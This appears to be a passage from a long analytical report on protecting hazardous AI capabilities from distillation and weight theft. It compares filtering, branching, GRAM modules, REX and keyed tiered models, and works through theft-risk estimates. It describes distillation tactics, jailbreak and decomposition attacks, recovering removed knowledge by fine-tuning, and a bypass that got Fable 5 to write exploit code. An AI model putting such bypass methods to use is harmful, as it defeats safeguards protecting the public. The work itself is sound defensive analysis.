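A limit on requests would rule out a campaign like Alibaba's, which by Anthropic's count peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. It would do much less against a distiller who wants one narrow skill. The main chemistry experiment used 5,000 answers, and on some tasks the student stopped improving after about 500. Ten colleagues who each sent 50 requests a day could collect 5,000 answers in ten days. A cap on outgoing data would not help either, because the whole training set came to 9.7 million tokens, or roughly 40 megabytes of text, which would take little more than an hour to send at 10 kilobytes a second.

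The developer can also look for patterns across requests. In Anthropic's example, a single prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning looks harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest distillation. The warning signs are high volume, repetitive wording and a focus on a few valuable skills.

Ordinary research can show all of these signs. A laboratory may ask the same question about thousands of gene variants, and a security team may submit every file in a large program for inspection. Someone testing the model's accuracy will send a long list of similar questions and save the replies. A laboratory may also want to train a small model on the answers to work offline with confidential samples. The developer could permit this, but someone would then have to secure the small model too.

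The content of the requests doesn't reliably reveal a user's purpose either. Anthropic describes a researcher who used Claude to compile an atlas of venom toxins from many kinds of animals and build a system for optimising them. The researcher's stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but the atlas could also have helped someone design paralysing agents. By design, Anthropic's biology classifier did not intervene in most of this work. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through trusted user programmes.

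Some defences make the answers less useful for training another model. Fable 5 had classifiers for distillation attempts, and Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning because the full text is especially useful for distillation. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from changing earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to expose the hidden reasoning. These measures protect the reasoning more than the final answers, but a finished protocol or exploit is useful even without the reasoning.

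The US advisory suggests that developers subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way to know. A false alarm in a privileged tier could be dangerous, because a biosecurity laboratory might act on a deliberately wrong temperature or dose. Refusing openly, or phoning the laboratory to ask about the requests, would be safer.

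Another possible defence is to adjust an open-weight model before release so that later training on a forbidden subject has less effect. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that resisted such training better than existing unlearning methods did. But it protects only models whose developers use it, and a distiller can pick a different student model.

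Keeping the vetted group small makes most of these defences more practical. The developer can learn what each laboratory normally does, and a proxy service can't add thousands of fake accounts to a programme that checks every member. The developer must still ensure that each account serves only the people it approved. Anthropic found one account that appeared to belong to a single user but was relaying requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers, including one who was planning research on the family of viruses that causes smallpox. Although one person is enough to leak a single answer, a small group has fewer people who could do so.

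## Is it safer to keep the hazardous part in a separate model, a removable module or behind a key?

A thief rarely gets everything a developer has. One intruder might copy the public model from a rented data centre, another might reach the machines that serve vetted laboratories, and a dishonest contractor might leave with a single file. If the public and the vetted laboratories use the same weights, either intruder gets the full capability. Other designs separate the hazardous knowledge from the rest, so a thief's gain depends on how much of that knowledge remains in the public part and whether the restricted part works by itself.

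### Branching off a second model

Kyle O'Brien proposed putting the hazardous material in a separate model, a design other researchers call branching. The developer trains a model on data with that material filtered out, then makes two copies. The public copy goes straight to post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and decline some requests. O'Brien thought this copy might be useful up to about the first year of a doctorate, which would be enough for nearly everyone. The copy for registered users first trains on the removed documents and any other sensitive material the developer has, then goes through post-training too.

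A branched public model comes from weights that never had the hazardous knowledge, so someone who steals it faces as much work as anyone attacking a filtered model. The other branch is a complete model that already contains the knowledge, so a thief can use it without further work.

The developer needs the removed documents to train the second copy, so it has to guard them too. The filter has already sorted them out of an enormous amount of text, and a thief with this archive and the public weights could do the extra training independently. O'Brien and colleagues expected a shortage of good hazardous text to be an attacker's greater obstacle, and the archive would remove that obstacle. The developer could delete the archive after training the second copy, but will probably want it for the next model. The same problem arises with any method that needs a labelled collection of hazardous text.

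*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) compared branching with other methods using a fixed amount of computation. Branching took no more computation than one ordinary training run, even though the researchers mixed general text into each branch's extra training. The greater expense is storing and running the finished models. A developer offering five combinations of abilities would need five complete models, some of which might have very few users.

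Branching takes less computing if the developer freezes the base model and trains only a small set of extra weights for each hazardous subject. These weights form a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, which describes a change to a large table of weights as the product of two much thinner tables and so needs far fewer numbers. Everyone can then share one base model, and the developer attaches the virology adapter only for virologists. The base model has still never been trained on hazardous text, and the hazardous part is a small file.

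### How GRAM steers learning into a module

GRAM, the method AE Studio developed with Anthropic, also produces a small removable file, but does so during the original training run. Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM adds a narrow extra block, or module, beside it for each hazardous subject. The rest of the model is called the core.

The developer labels the training text by subject, and the label determines which parts of the model run and which learn. On ordinary text, the core always runs and learns. Occasionally one randomly chosen module does too, so that the core learns to work with or without a module attached. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run, and the other modules stay off. The virology module always learns from this text, but the core learns from it only some of the time. Over the training run, knowledge of virology therefore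 collects in the virology module.

After training, each layer adds up the outputs of whichever blocks the developer has left in place:

layer output = *E*₁(*x*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*x*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*x*) + …

Here *x* is the layer's input, *E*₁ is the core's block and the other *E*s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if the developer keeps that module and 0 if the developer deletes it.

Anthropic simplifies when it describes the core as frozen while the model learns from dual-use text. In the most realistic experiments, the core also learned from about half of the hazardous batches. This setting, which the researchers call auxiliary spread, matters for theft because it affects how much hazardous knowledge ends up in the public copy.

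### What the compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues judged their models by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Raw losses are hard to compare between subjects, so they converted them into a compute ratio. They trained a baseline model on all the data and recorded how its loss on each subject fell over time. For any other model, they found the point at which the baseline had been equally good:

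compute ratio = (baseline training steps needed to reach the model's loss) / (steps in the baseline's whole run)

A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the subject as well as the finished baseline. A ratio of 0.5 means it does only as well as the baseline did halfway through training. The ideal is at least 1 for subjects the developer keeps and 0 for those it removes. But even a model trained on no virology papers scores well above 0, because training on English and general science helps it predict them.

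An early experiment with two million children's stories shows the effect of the auxiliary spread setting. The researchers treated four story topics, such as alien encounters, as hazardous. When stories on those topics never updated the core, the compute ratio on the removed topics was 0.69 and the core's performance on other topics was 0.90. When they always updated it, those figures rose to 0.89 and 0.97. A developer worried about theft of the public copy could keep hazardous text from ever updating the core and accept a slightly weaker product.

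### The 800-million-parameter experiment

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained models of 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each of these subjects had its own module of 49.2 million parameters. The general text included scientific papers in the same format as the hazardous ones, so that a model could not do better on virology papers just by learning their layout.

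With its modules deleted, the GRAM model predicted text on the removed subjects about as poorly as models trained on filtered data, and it stayed close to the baseline on general text. GRAM produced five combinations of abilities in one training run, while filtering needed five runs. LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM for the same amount of training.

The researchers then tried to restore each removed subject by fine-tuning on 512 passages, about 0.5 million tokens. They trained the model on these passages up to 200 times and recorded its best result. GRAM, the adapters and filtering resisted about equally, while MaxEnt, an unlearning method, lost most of its effect. The story experiment showed the same pattern with a smaller attack. Fine-tuning raised the compute ratio on removed topics from 0.78 to 0.87 for filtering, from 0.77 to 0.86 for GRAM and from 0.84 to 0.98 for MaxEnt.

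Against this attack, a thief with only the public part of a GRAM model would be little better off than one with a filtered model. But the attack was weak. It used 512 passages, or half a million tokens, which is about 1.3% of the text each module learned from. A state capable of stealing frontier weights could certainly find more, and O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with nearly 600 times as many tokens. Roland and colleagues say that their budget represents a limited adversary, and that an attacker with much more text or computing power should partly recover the knowledge even from a filtered model.

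### When half the labels are missing

GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete. The researchers trained 400-million-parameter models with the labels hidden on half of the training text. Filtering and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary, so unlabelled virology papers trained the shared weights. GRAM ran and trained every module on unlabelled text.

With its modules deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the hazardous subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. A ratio of 0.85 means that a thief who stole the filtered model would get one that predicts hazardous text as well as the baseline did 85% of the way through training. GRAM's advantage came with slightly worse general performance, a ratio of 0.96 on ordinary text against 0.99 for the other two.

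The researchers think a module that already specialises in virology absorbs most of what further virology text teaches, even when that text isn't labelled as virology. They have not tested this directly. They also hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier would miss some kinds of document more than others, such as papers that use unusual terms. Roland and colleagues list such errors among the open questions in their shorter account of the work. If a whole branch of a subject were never labelled, no module might specialise in it and the knowledge could spread through the core.

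### Does the separation hold in larger models?

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training data to match. GRAM and the adapters performed similarly to filtering at every size. On the removed subjects, larger models fell further behind their baselines and recovered less when attacked.

Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers ran the test. The attacker always had 0.5 million tokens, while the models' training data grew with model size. By the paper's proportions, the attack text equaled about 20% of each module's training text at the smallest size and about 0.2% at the largest. A real attacker could collect more text for a more valuable model.

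The compute ratio also compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and bigger baselines are better at everything. In absolute terms, the bigger models were still better at the subjects they were meant to forget. A thief who wants help with virology cares about the absolute level, so the trend does not mean the public part of a frontier model would be less useful to steal.

Five billion parameters is far below the size of a frontier model, and the two largest sizes had only one training run each. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, but did not test whether they could plan an experiment or find a software flaw. They also left out post-training, which every commercial model goes through and which could strengthen or weaken the separation. Some dual-use subjects may overlap so much with ordinary science that no method can separate them cleanly.

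In the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' post, a reader raised the common objection that a model could infer the missing knowledge or get it from the prompt. The reply mentioned monitoring, and also argued that processing millions of tokens of virology for each task takes more computation than using a model already trained on the subject. The extra computation would also hinder someone who stole the model.

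### Moving the knowledge out of a finished model

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a removable part on much larger models and included post-training. Its method, REX, starts from a model that has already learned the hazardous subject. REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router picks a few of them for each token.

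REX adds eight new experts to every layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text uses most relative to general text. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, and the model processes general text without them. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and other text elsewhere. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU unlearning to reduce any remaining hazardous knowledge.

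The original 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test of hazardous biology. After removal and cleanup it scored 32.4%, where guessing would give 25%. Putting the experts back raised the score to 80.8%, so a thief with both parts would have nearly all of the original model's knowledge of the subject. The public version also lost some general knowledge, scoring 77.2% on a broad academic exam compared with the original's 82.4%.

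The researchers' main claim is that the removal survives post-training. They reattached the experts, trained the whole model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, and removed the experts again. The public version's biology score rose only to 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%.

That procedure works only for a developer, who has the experts to reattach. A thief with the public core would have to train it without them, and the researchers tested a similar case. When they gave the core the same instruction training directly, its biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, even though they had removed the life-science material from the instructions. Two other models ended at 64.6% and 55.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia did not help the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* at all, so REX appears to leave a good deal of hidden knowledge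 in the core.

The scores before unlearning support the same conclusion. Removing the experts alone left Qwen3.5 at 62.9%, so the weights that the developer would give to the public kept about two-thirds of the original model's margin over guessing. A developer can apply REX to a model it already has, which makes the method attractive. On this evidence, though, someone who stole only the public part would get much more from it than from a model that had never trained on the subject.

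### A small file that completes the model

Weights commonly take up two bytes per parameter. At that rate, one of GRAM's 49.2-million-parameter modules takes up about 98 megabytes, and the 800-million-parameter core takes up 1.6 gigabytes. With a 5-billion-parameter core, the core would take up 10 gigabytes and a 351-million-parameter module about 700 megabytes.

Because a module is smaller than a complete model, it is probably easier to isolate but also easier to steal, although nobody has tested this trade-off in practice. The developer can store the module encrypted in one place, load it only on the few machines that serve vetted users, and keep track of every backup. But if the developer capped outgoing data at 10 kilobytes a second, a thief could send out the module in under three hours, while the core would take nearly two days.

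A stolen module is useful only to someone who has the matching core. It consists of neurons trained to work on the internal signals of one particular model, so it can't produce text by itself. If the developer keeps the core private, a thief has to steal both parts. The core will usually be easier to steal, because the developer runs it on many more machines.

Roland and colleagues suggest that developers could use modular training for open-weight releases and delete the hazardous modules before publishing the core model. If a developer did this but kept copies of the modules for vetted laboratories, a thief would need to steal only a module, because the core would already be public. The developer would therefore have to guard each module as carefully as a complete unredacted model of the same ability, and the module's smaller file would be easier to steal.

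A developer might try to make a stolen module useless by changing the core. The REX experiments give this idea mixed support. The researchers removed the experts before the cleanup altered the rest of the model, then put them back. On Qwen3.5, the reattached experts brought the biology score almost back to its original level. On another model, Intern-S2, the score reached only 61.9%, compared with 79.4% before the cleanup, though further training by the developer raised it to 78.6%. Changing the core could therefore inconvenience someone who has the module but not yet the core, but it wouldn't stop a thief who had kept a copy of the old core.

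Machines that serve vetted users hold both parts in memory, so an intruder there gets both, whichever design the developer chose. Modules can still limit what is stolen, because each machine needs only the modules its users need. GRAM's four modules allow 16 combinations from one training run, and a thief who broke into machines holding only the virology module for a virology laboratory would not get the cybersecurity module. Adapters work less well for users who need several subjects, because performance fell in every category when the researchers attached all the adapters at once.

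### A key to weights that everyone has

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach with Tiered Language Models. The published weights include the restricted capability, but only people with a secret key can use it.

Earlier researchers trained models to reveal certain knowledge only when the prompt contained a secret phrase, but training on a small number of examples was enough to recover the locked ability without the phrase. El Feghali and colleagues therefore moved the secret out of the prompt. Their key is a list of swaps. Each swap exchanges the weights of two small units in different layers of the model, either two neurons or two attention heads (the parts that relate one word to others in the text). Moving the weights changes what the model computes, even though their values stay the same. In the main experiments,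 the swaps involved about 5% of the weights.

A developer can't add such a key to an ordinary model. Random swaps of the same extent cut Qwen-3-8B's score on an academic exam from 74.7% to 50.8%. A model has to be trained from the start to work in both arrangements. During this joint training, the movable 5% of the weights are updated only while the swaps are in place, so the public arrangement comes to rely on the other 95%. The developer then freezes that 95% and trains the movable weights on the restricted material with the key applied, while a penalty keeps the public arrangement's behaviour from changing.

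The researchers built models of 180 million and 650 million parameters, which are too small for dangerous knowledge, and used harmless stand-ins. With the key, a model learned Spanish, learned to follow instructions, or recalled all 400 invented biographies. Without the key, it showed no improvement in Spanish, followed instructions poorly and recalled none of the biographies. Preparing the keyed version can add as little as 5% to pretraining computation if it trains on only every twentieth step.

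### How well does the key hold?

In one security test, an attacker without the key fine-tuned the public arrangement on half of the biographies. The model learned that half but recalled nothing from the other half, even after 100 passes through the text, and did no better than a model that had never seen any biographies. This is good evidence that the facts were not easily recoverable from the public arrangement. It is weaker evidence for a subject like virology, where knowing half the facts helps a model work out others.

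In another test, the attacker had only part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until that part included more than 90% of the swaps, so a partial leak would be almost useless to an attacker. Real leaks may seldom be partial, though, because a vetted user who copies the key to the wrong place will usually copy all of it.

The remaining test looked for traces of the key in the weights. Private training tends to leave the movable neurons with smaller weights than their neighbours. An attacker who knew how many movable neurons there were could use this to identify them with an F1 score of about 54%, where 100% would mean finding every one without a false alarm. Identifying them doesn't reveal which neuron swaps with which. The key for the smaller model contains about 48,000 bits, so blind guessing would be hopeless.

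A cleverer search might find the key. The keyed arrangement has to predict ordinary English well, so an attacker could check guesses without any of the restricted text. El Feghali and colleagues list structured searches among the attacks they did not try, and they offer no cryptographic proof of security. Anyone who downloads the weights can also keep them and wait for better methods.

### If the key leaks

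The researchers present the key's small size as an advantage because the developer can easily send it to authorised users. For a model of 100 billion parameters, they estimate that the most compact form of the key would be about 266 kilobytes, compared with 1.9 gigabytes for an adapter of similar ability. But a thief could also copy a key that small in less than half a minute, even if outgoing data were limited to 10 kilobytes a second.

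A developer can't simply replace a leaked key, because each key matches one set of weights and a new key would need a model trained to work with it. The developer could publish that model, but everyone who had saved the old one could still unlock it with the leaked key. A key posted online gives the capability to everyone who downloaded the weights, whereas a module stolen from a developer with a private core gives it to one thief, who still has to get the core.

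The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people hold the key. The design is meant to let organisations run the model privately on their own machines, and each one needs the key to do so. If they all receive the same key, no one could tell from a leaked copy who had leaked it. The developer could instead keep the key and run the unlocked model for vetted users, as it would with a closed model. Fewer people could then lose the key, but laboratories could no longer work in private, and one stolen key would still unlock every released copy.

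Using several keys can limit the damage if someone obtains one of them. In one experiment, researchers gave a model three nested tiers, each with its own key and its own language to learn. Someone who obtained only the key to the lowest tier would unlock only that tier.

Roland and colleagues compared LoRA and GRAM on small models, and the keyed models are even smaller, so the table's entries for these designs are provisional.

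| Design | Where the hazardous knowledge is | What theft of the public part yields | What theft of the restricted part yields | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights with safeguards | In every copy | Full capability | Full capability | One training run and one model to serve |
| Separate training runs | In the full model and the text removed from the other | A filtered model | Full capability | A training run for each version |
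| Branching | In the further-trained copy and the removed documents | A filtered model | Full capability | Some extra training, and a complete model to serve for each version |
| LoRA adapter | In a small file beside a filtered base | A filtered model | Little alone, full capability with the base | About one training run; adapters combine poorly |
| GRAM module | Mostly in a small file beside the core | Roughly a filtered model | Little alone, full capability with the core | About one training run, plus labelling the data and a more complex training system |
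| REX experts | In the added experts, with much left in the core | A model that ordinary training partly restores | Little alone, nearly full capability with the core | Further training of a finished model, and some loss of general knowledge |
| Tiered Language Model | In the published weights, usable with the key | Nothing to steal, since the weights are public | A tiny key that unlocks every released copy | From about 5% more pretraining computation, and permanent protection of the key |

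## Does a privileged tier undo what redaction achieves?

Each of these designs leaves the full capability somewhere, whether in a second model, a removable module or weights that need a key. A critic can object that redaction therefore protects nobody for long, since files are easy to copy and one theft could give everyone what the developer removed from the public version. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models forced attackers to do extra training, but someone who already had an unfiltered model would not need to do it. Roland and colleagues call separate models for different users the gold standard of access control, but they tested attacks on models with a capability removed, not theft of the complete model.

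The critic is right about the damage a theft could do. Whether that makes redaction pointless depends on how likely a theft is, how far the stolen copy spreads and what the developer would have done without redaction. It might have offered the full model to everyone behind safeguards, as Anthropic does with Fable, or never trained the capability into the model.

### A worked example with invented numbers

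Suppose 1,000 people want an AI model's help with a serious attack, and we count how many get it in one year. All the numbers in this example are invented and only show how the risks combine.

If the public product is a full model with safeguards, suppose 2% of these 1,000 people, or 20, get past the safeguards. If it is redacted, suppose only 0.1%, or 1 person, finds enough hazardous knowledge in it.

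Redaction could plausibly stop some misuse that safeguards miss, because safeguards have to allow ordinary scientific questions. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) describes decomposition attacks, in which someone splits a harmful request into technical questions that each look harmless. For example, either a student or an attacker might ask which parts of a virus human antibodies recognise. A developer can't block every such question without losing legitimate users, but a model that never learned advanced virology would answer the specialist ones badly for everyone.

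The retained model adds two more routes. If there is a 3% chance each year that someone steals its weights, and the stolen copy reaches 200 of the 1,000 people, theft adds an average of 6 people a year, although in most years it adds none. If there is also a 10% chance each year that outsiders take over a vetted account, and 5 of the 1,000 then use it, that adds an average of 0.5 people a year.

| Route to the capability | Full model for everyone, with safeguards | Redacted public model plus retained model | Capability never trained |
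|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Stolen full weights | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Compromised vetted accounts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total people per year | 26.5 | 7.5 | 1 |

The first option includes a privileged tier because Anthropic and OpenAI both run one alongside their safeguarded public models. Without that tier, the option's total would be 26.

The same totals can be written in symbols. Let *N* be the number of would-be misusers, *s* the share who get past the safeguards and *r* the share who succeed with the redacted model. Let *T* be the average number who get the capability through theft, and *A* the average number who get it through compromised accounts:

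safeguards only = *Ns* + *T* + *A*

redaction with a retained model = *Nr* + *T* + *A*

never trained = *Nr*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *N*(*s* − *r*), or 19 people. *T* and *A* cancel because a developer that offers the full model to everyone could also lose the full weights. Subtracting the third line from the second leaves *T* + *A*, or 6.5 people, so the retained model accounts for the whole difference between redaction and never training.

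The critic's objection therefore fails for a developer that already sells a full model behind safeguards, because redacting the public version reduces misuse even if the developer keeps the original. The objection holds for a developer that has never trained the capability, because training a full model for vetted users creates a new risk. In this example, never training the capability would keep it from 25.5 more people than safeguards alone would. Redacting the public version and retaining the full model keeps it from 19 of them, or about three-quarters. These figures leave out the vaccines and software fixes that vetted users might produce with the retained model.

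The cancellation also assumes that a thief is equally likely to get the full weights in both cases. A public product needs its weights on far more machines than a small tier does, so redaction could reduce the chance of theft. If the chance fell from 3% to 1%, the total for redaction would fall from 7.5 to 3.5. But attackers who can no longer jailbreak the public product may put more effort into stealing the retained model. They would have to raise the chance of theft from 3% to 12.5% before redaction did as badly as safeguards alone.

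### Changing the chance of theft

Nobody knows the real chance of theft, so the comparison should cover a wide range.

| Chance of theft per year | Safeguards only | Redaction with a retained model | Never trained | Share of never training's benefit that redaction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 97% |
| 1% | 22.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 88% |
| 3% | 26.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 10% | 40.5 | 21.5 | 1 | 48% |
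| 30% | 80.5 | 61.5 | 1 | 24% |

In every row of the table, 19 fewer people have the capability under redaction than under safeguards. But at a theft rate of about 9%, as many people gain the capability through the retained model as redaction keeps from having it. Above that rate, the developer loses more than half of the benefit it could have had by never training that model.

Small annual risks also accumulate. If the chance of theft is 3% every year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. At 1% a year the ten-year figure is about 10%, and at 10% a year it is 65%.

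A stolen copy keeps working after the year of the theft, so the retained model compares worse over the long term. If any theft gives the same 200 people lasting access, the average number with a stolen copy is 6 in the first year, 23 in the fourth and about 53 in the tenth. By the fourth year, this exceeds the 19 people whom redaction keeps from the capability each year. Relying on safeguards alone would carry the same growing risk, while the total for never training would stay at 1.

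A stolen model may matter less as it ages. Rosen and Covino estimate in *After Mythos* that China's AI ecosystem is roughly seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If other developers publish unredacted models with the same capability, the stolen copy adds little to what anyone can download. A model that finds software flaws also becomes less useful as engineers fix the flaws it can find. But knowledge of how to make a pathogen stays dangerous for much longer.

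Deleting the retained model ends the risk that it will be stolen. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI emphasises preventing unauthorised copying of a model until its developer publishes or securely deletes it. But a developer that replaces each retained model with a newer one always has a model that could be stolen. If the risk of theft is 3% a year, the developer has a 26% chance of losing at least one full model over ten years, even if it deletes every old version on time.

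One developer's caution doesn't protect another's weights either. If five developers each had a 3% chance of theft a year, and the thefts were independent, the chance that at least one lost a full model would be 14% each year and 78% over ten years. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind as accepting that its safety framework protects society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. A developer that never trains a capability therefore avoids adding to the risk, but it can't by itself reduce the risk to the example's 1 person.

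### Lone users, criminal groups and states

The totals hide large differences between attackers, so the next table separates criminal groups from states, again with invented numbers. Suppose the 3% chance of theft consists of 0.5% for criminal groups and 2.5% for states. A criminal group sells its copy to 200 of the 1,000 people. A state keeps its copy for its own use, but there is a 20% chance that the copy then leaks and reaches all 1,000. The 1,000 people do not include government employees, so the table leaves out what the state itself does with the model.

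| How people get the capability | Safeguards only | Redaction with a retained model | Never trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone users, through the public product | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Criminal groups, through accounts and theft | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| States, through theft followed by a leak | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Redaction helps most against lone users. They can try thousands of prompts on a public product, but few could break into a developer's servers or deceive a vetted laboratory. Anterola and colleagues sort cyber attackers into five tiers, with unskilled people who make many attempts at the bottom and states at the top. In their model, AI lets attackers try more often, and for the lowest three tiers it also makes each attempt more likely to succeed. If that assumption is right, redacting the public model denies help to the attackers who would gain most from it. A lone user benefits from the retained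 model only if someone else steals it or shares an account.

A criminal group can phish a vetted scientist, buy stolen login details or bribe a contractor, and these methods work just as well after the developer has redacted the public model. Rosen and Covino judge that most frontier companies' security leaves them exposed to highly capable criminals as well as states. A group that steals the weights may keep them to itself, because it could earn more by running the model and charging for answers than by selling a file that customers could resell. Those customers would still get the capability, so keeping the weights private would slow the model's spread more than it would prevent misuse.

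Redacting the public model does little to stop a state that can steal the unredacted one. If the developer never trained the capability, the state could not steal it, but a state with its own AI laboratories and biologists could build something similar later, so theft may mainly save it time. It matters more to everyone else whether the state can keep its copy secret.

A state that stole the weights would have good reasons to keep them secret, since a leak would end its advantage, reveal the theft and give its enemies the same tool. But governments have lost dangerous software before. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and within weeks the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread around the world. A frontier model is a much larger file and needs expensive hardware, so fewer people could use a leaked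 copy. A state might also pass the weights to a domestic company or an allied group with weaker security.

The total for redaction with a retained model depends heavily on the chance of such a leak. It is 7.5 at the assumed 20%, 3.75 at 5%, and 17.5 at 60%. A developer can lower the chance of a leak only by making the original theft harder, because it cannot control how the state guards its copy.

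### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A weakness in a public product can affect the privileged tier when both use the same weights, as an event in June 2026 showed. On June 12, three days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

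Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company objected that a narrow bypass should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and said this standard would stop the sale of nearly all new frontier models.

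Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers. Their prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. By this account, the bypass did not expose any ability unique to Mythos 5. Anthropic stood to benefit from that conclusion, although it worked on the review with the government and Amazon.

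Access returned in stages, starting on June 26, when the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models."

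The reported bypass concerned Fable, the public product, but vetted defenders lost access to Mythos too. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list as an advantage of tiered access that a safety failure in the lowest tier does not give anyone the abilities of the highest. That holds only if the tiers use different weights. Fable and Mythos share weights, so a user who gets past enough of Fable's safeguards is using Mythos, and each reported bypass raises the question of how much of Mythos it exposes. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic released Fable at all if Mythos is so dangerous and people can jailbreak guardrails. A developer whose public model was redacted could answer that a jailbreak would reach only what redaction had missed.

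The suspension is weaker evidence about the government's reasons. The letter did not explain them, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials included Mythos 5 because it shared Fable's weights. Even if the retained model had been separate, officials might have restricted it just to keep a powerful cyber model from foreign users. They allowed Mythos 5 back first, which suggests that they found a small group of known organisations easier to approve than the general public.

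### Probabilities that nobody has measured

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is consistent with the example's theft rate of 3% a year, but also with much higher rates. Suppose five developers had each guarded a frontier model for three years, and every theft had come to light. The chance of seeing no thefts would still be about one in five at a rate of 10% a year, and about one in twenty at 18%.

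Anterola and colleagues have tried to set a target for acceptable exposure. They calculate the expected harm from each kind of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. They adjust the result for how widely the developer releases the model, setting public access at 1. On their central assumptions, the extra harm stays below $1 billion a year only if the developer's controls reduce effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

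The worked example falls far short of that target. In it, 6.5 people a year gain the capability through the retained model, about a third of the 20 who succeed through the safeguarded public product. To reach 1.5% of 20, or 0.3 people, the developer would have to prevent every account compromise and hold the chance of theft to 0.15% a year. Counting people is only a rough substitute for measuring harm, so this comparison is more useful for showing the scale of the problem than for setting a theft rate.

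The 1.5% figure is uncertain because it depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and on the researchers' guesses about how much each form of access reduces risk. They describe it as a target for auditors and do not claim that any existing programme meets it. To check whether a programme does, auditors would need to know how often identity checks approve the wrong person, how often outsiders take over accounts, how often monitoring misses misuse and how well the developer protects its weights.

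The example also treats everyone who gets the capability as equally dangerous. Someone who gets past a classifier may obtain one useful answer before the developer notices, whereas someone with stolen weights can work unobserved for years. Suppose each person with stolen weights does five times as much harm as each of the others. The totals become 50.5 for safeguards only, 31.5 for redaction with a retained model and 1 for never training. Redaction's total is still 19 lower than that of safeguards only, but the amount by which it exceeds never training grows from 6.5 to 30.5.

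### Failures that happen together

Steady, small-scale misuse and a rare disaster can have the same average success rate. If 1,000 people try to misuse a model each year, a 2% success rate could mean that 20 of them each find their own way past the safeguards every year. It could also mean that once in fifty years someone publishes a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and all 1,000 use it. Both average 20 successful attackers a year, but society may find it much harder to cope with 1,000 at once.

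Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Before Fable 5 launched, an external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but Anthropic said the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. If someone publishes such a jailbreak, the developer can train a new classifier or take the product offline, so the 2% in the example refers to a shorter-lived failure than the 3%.

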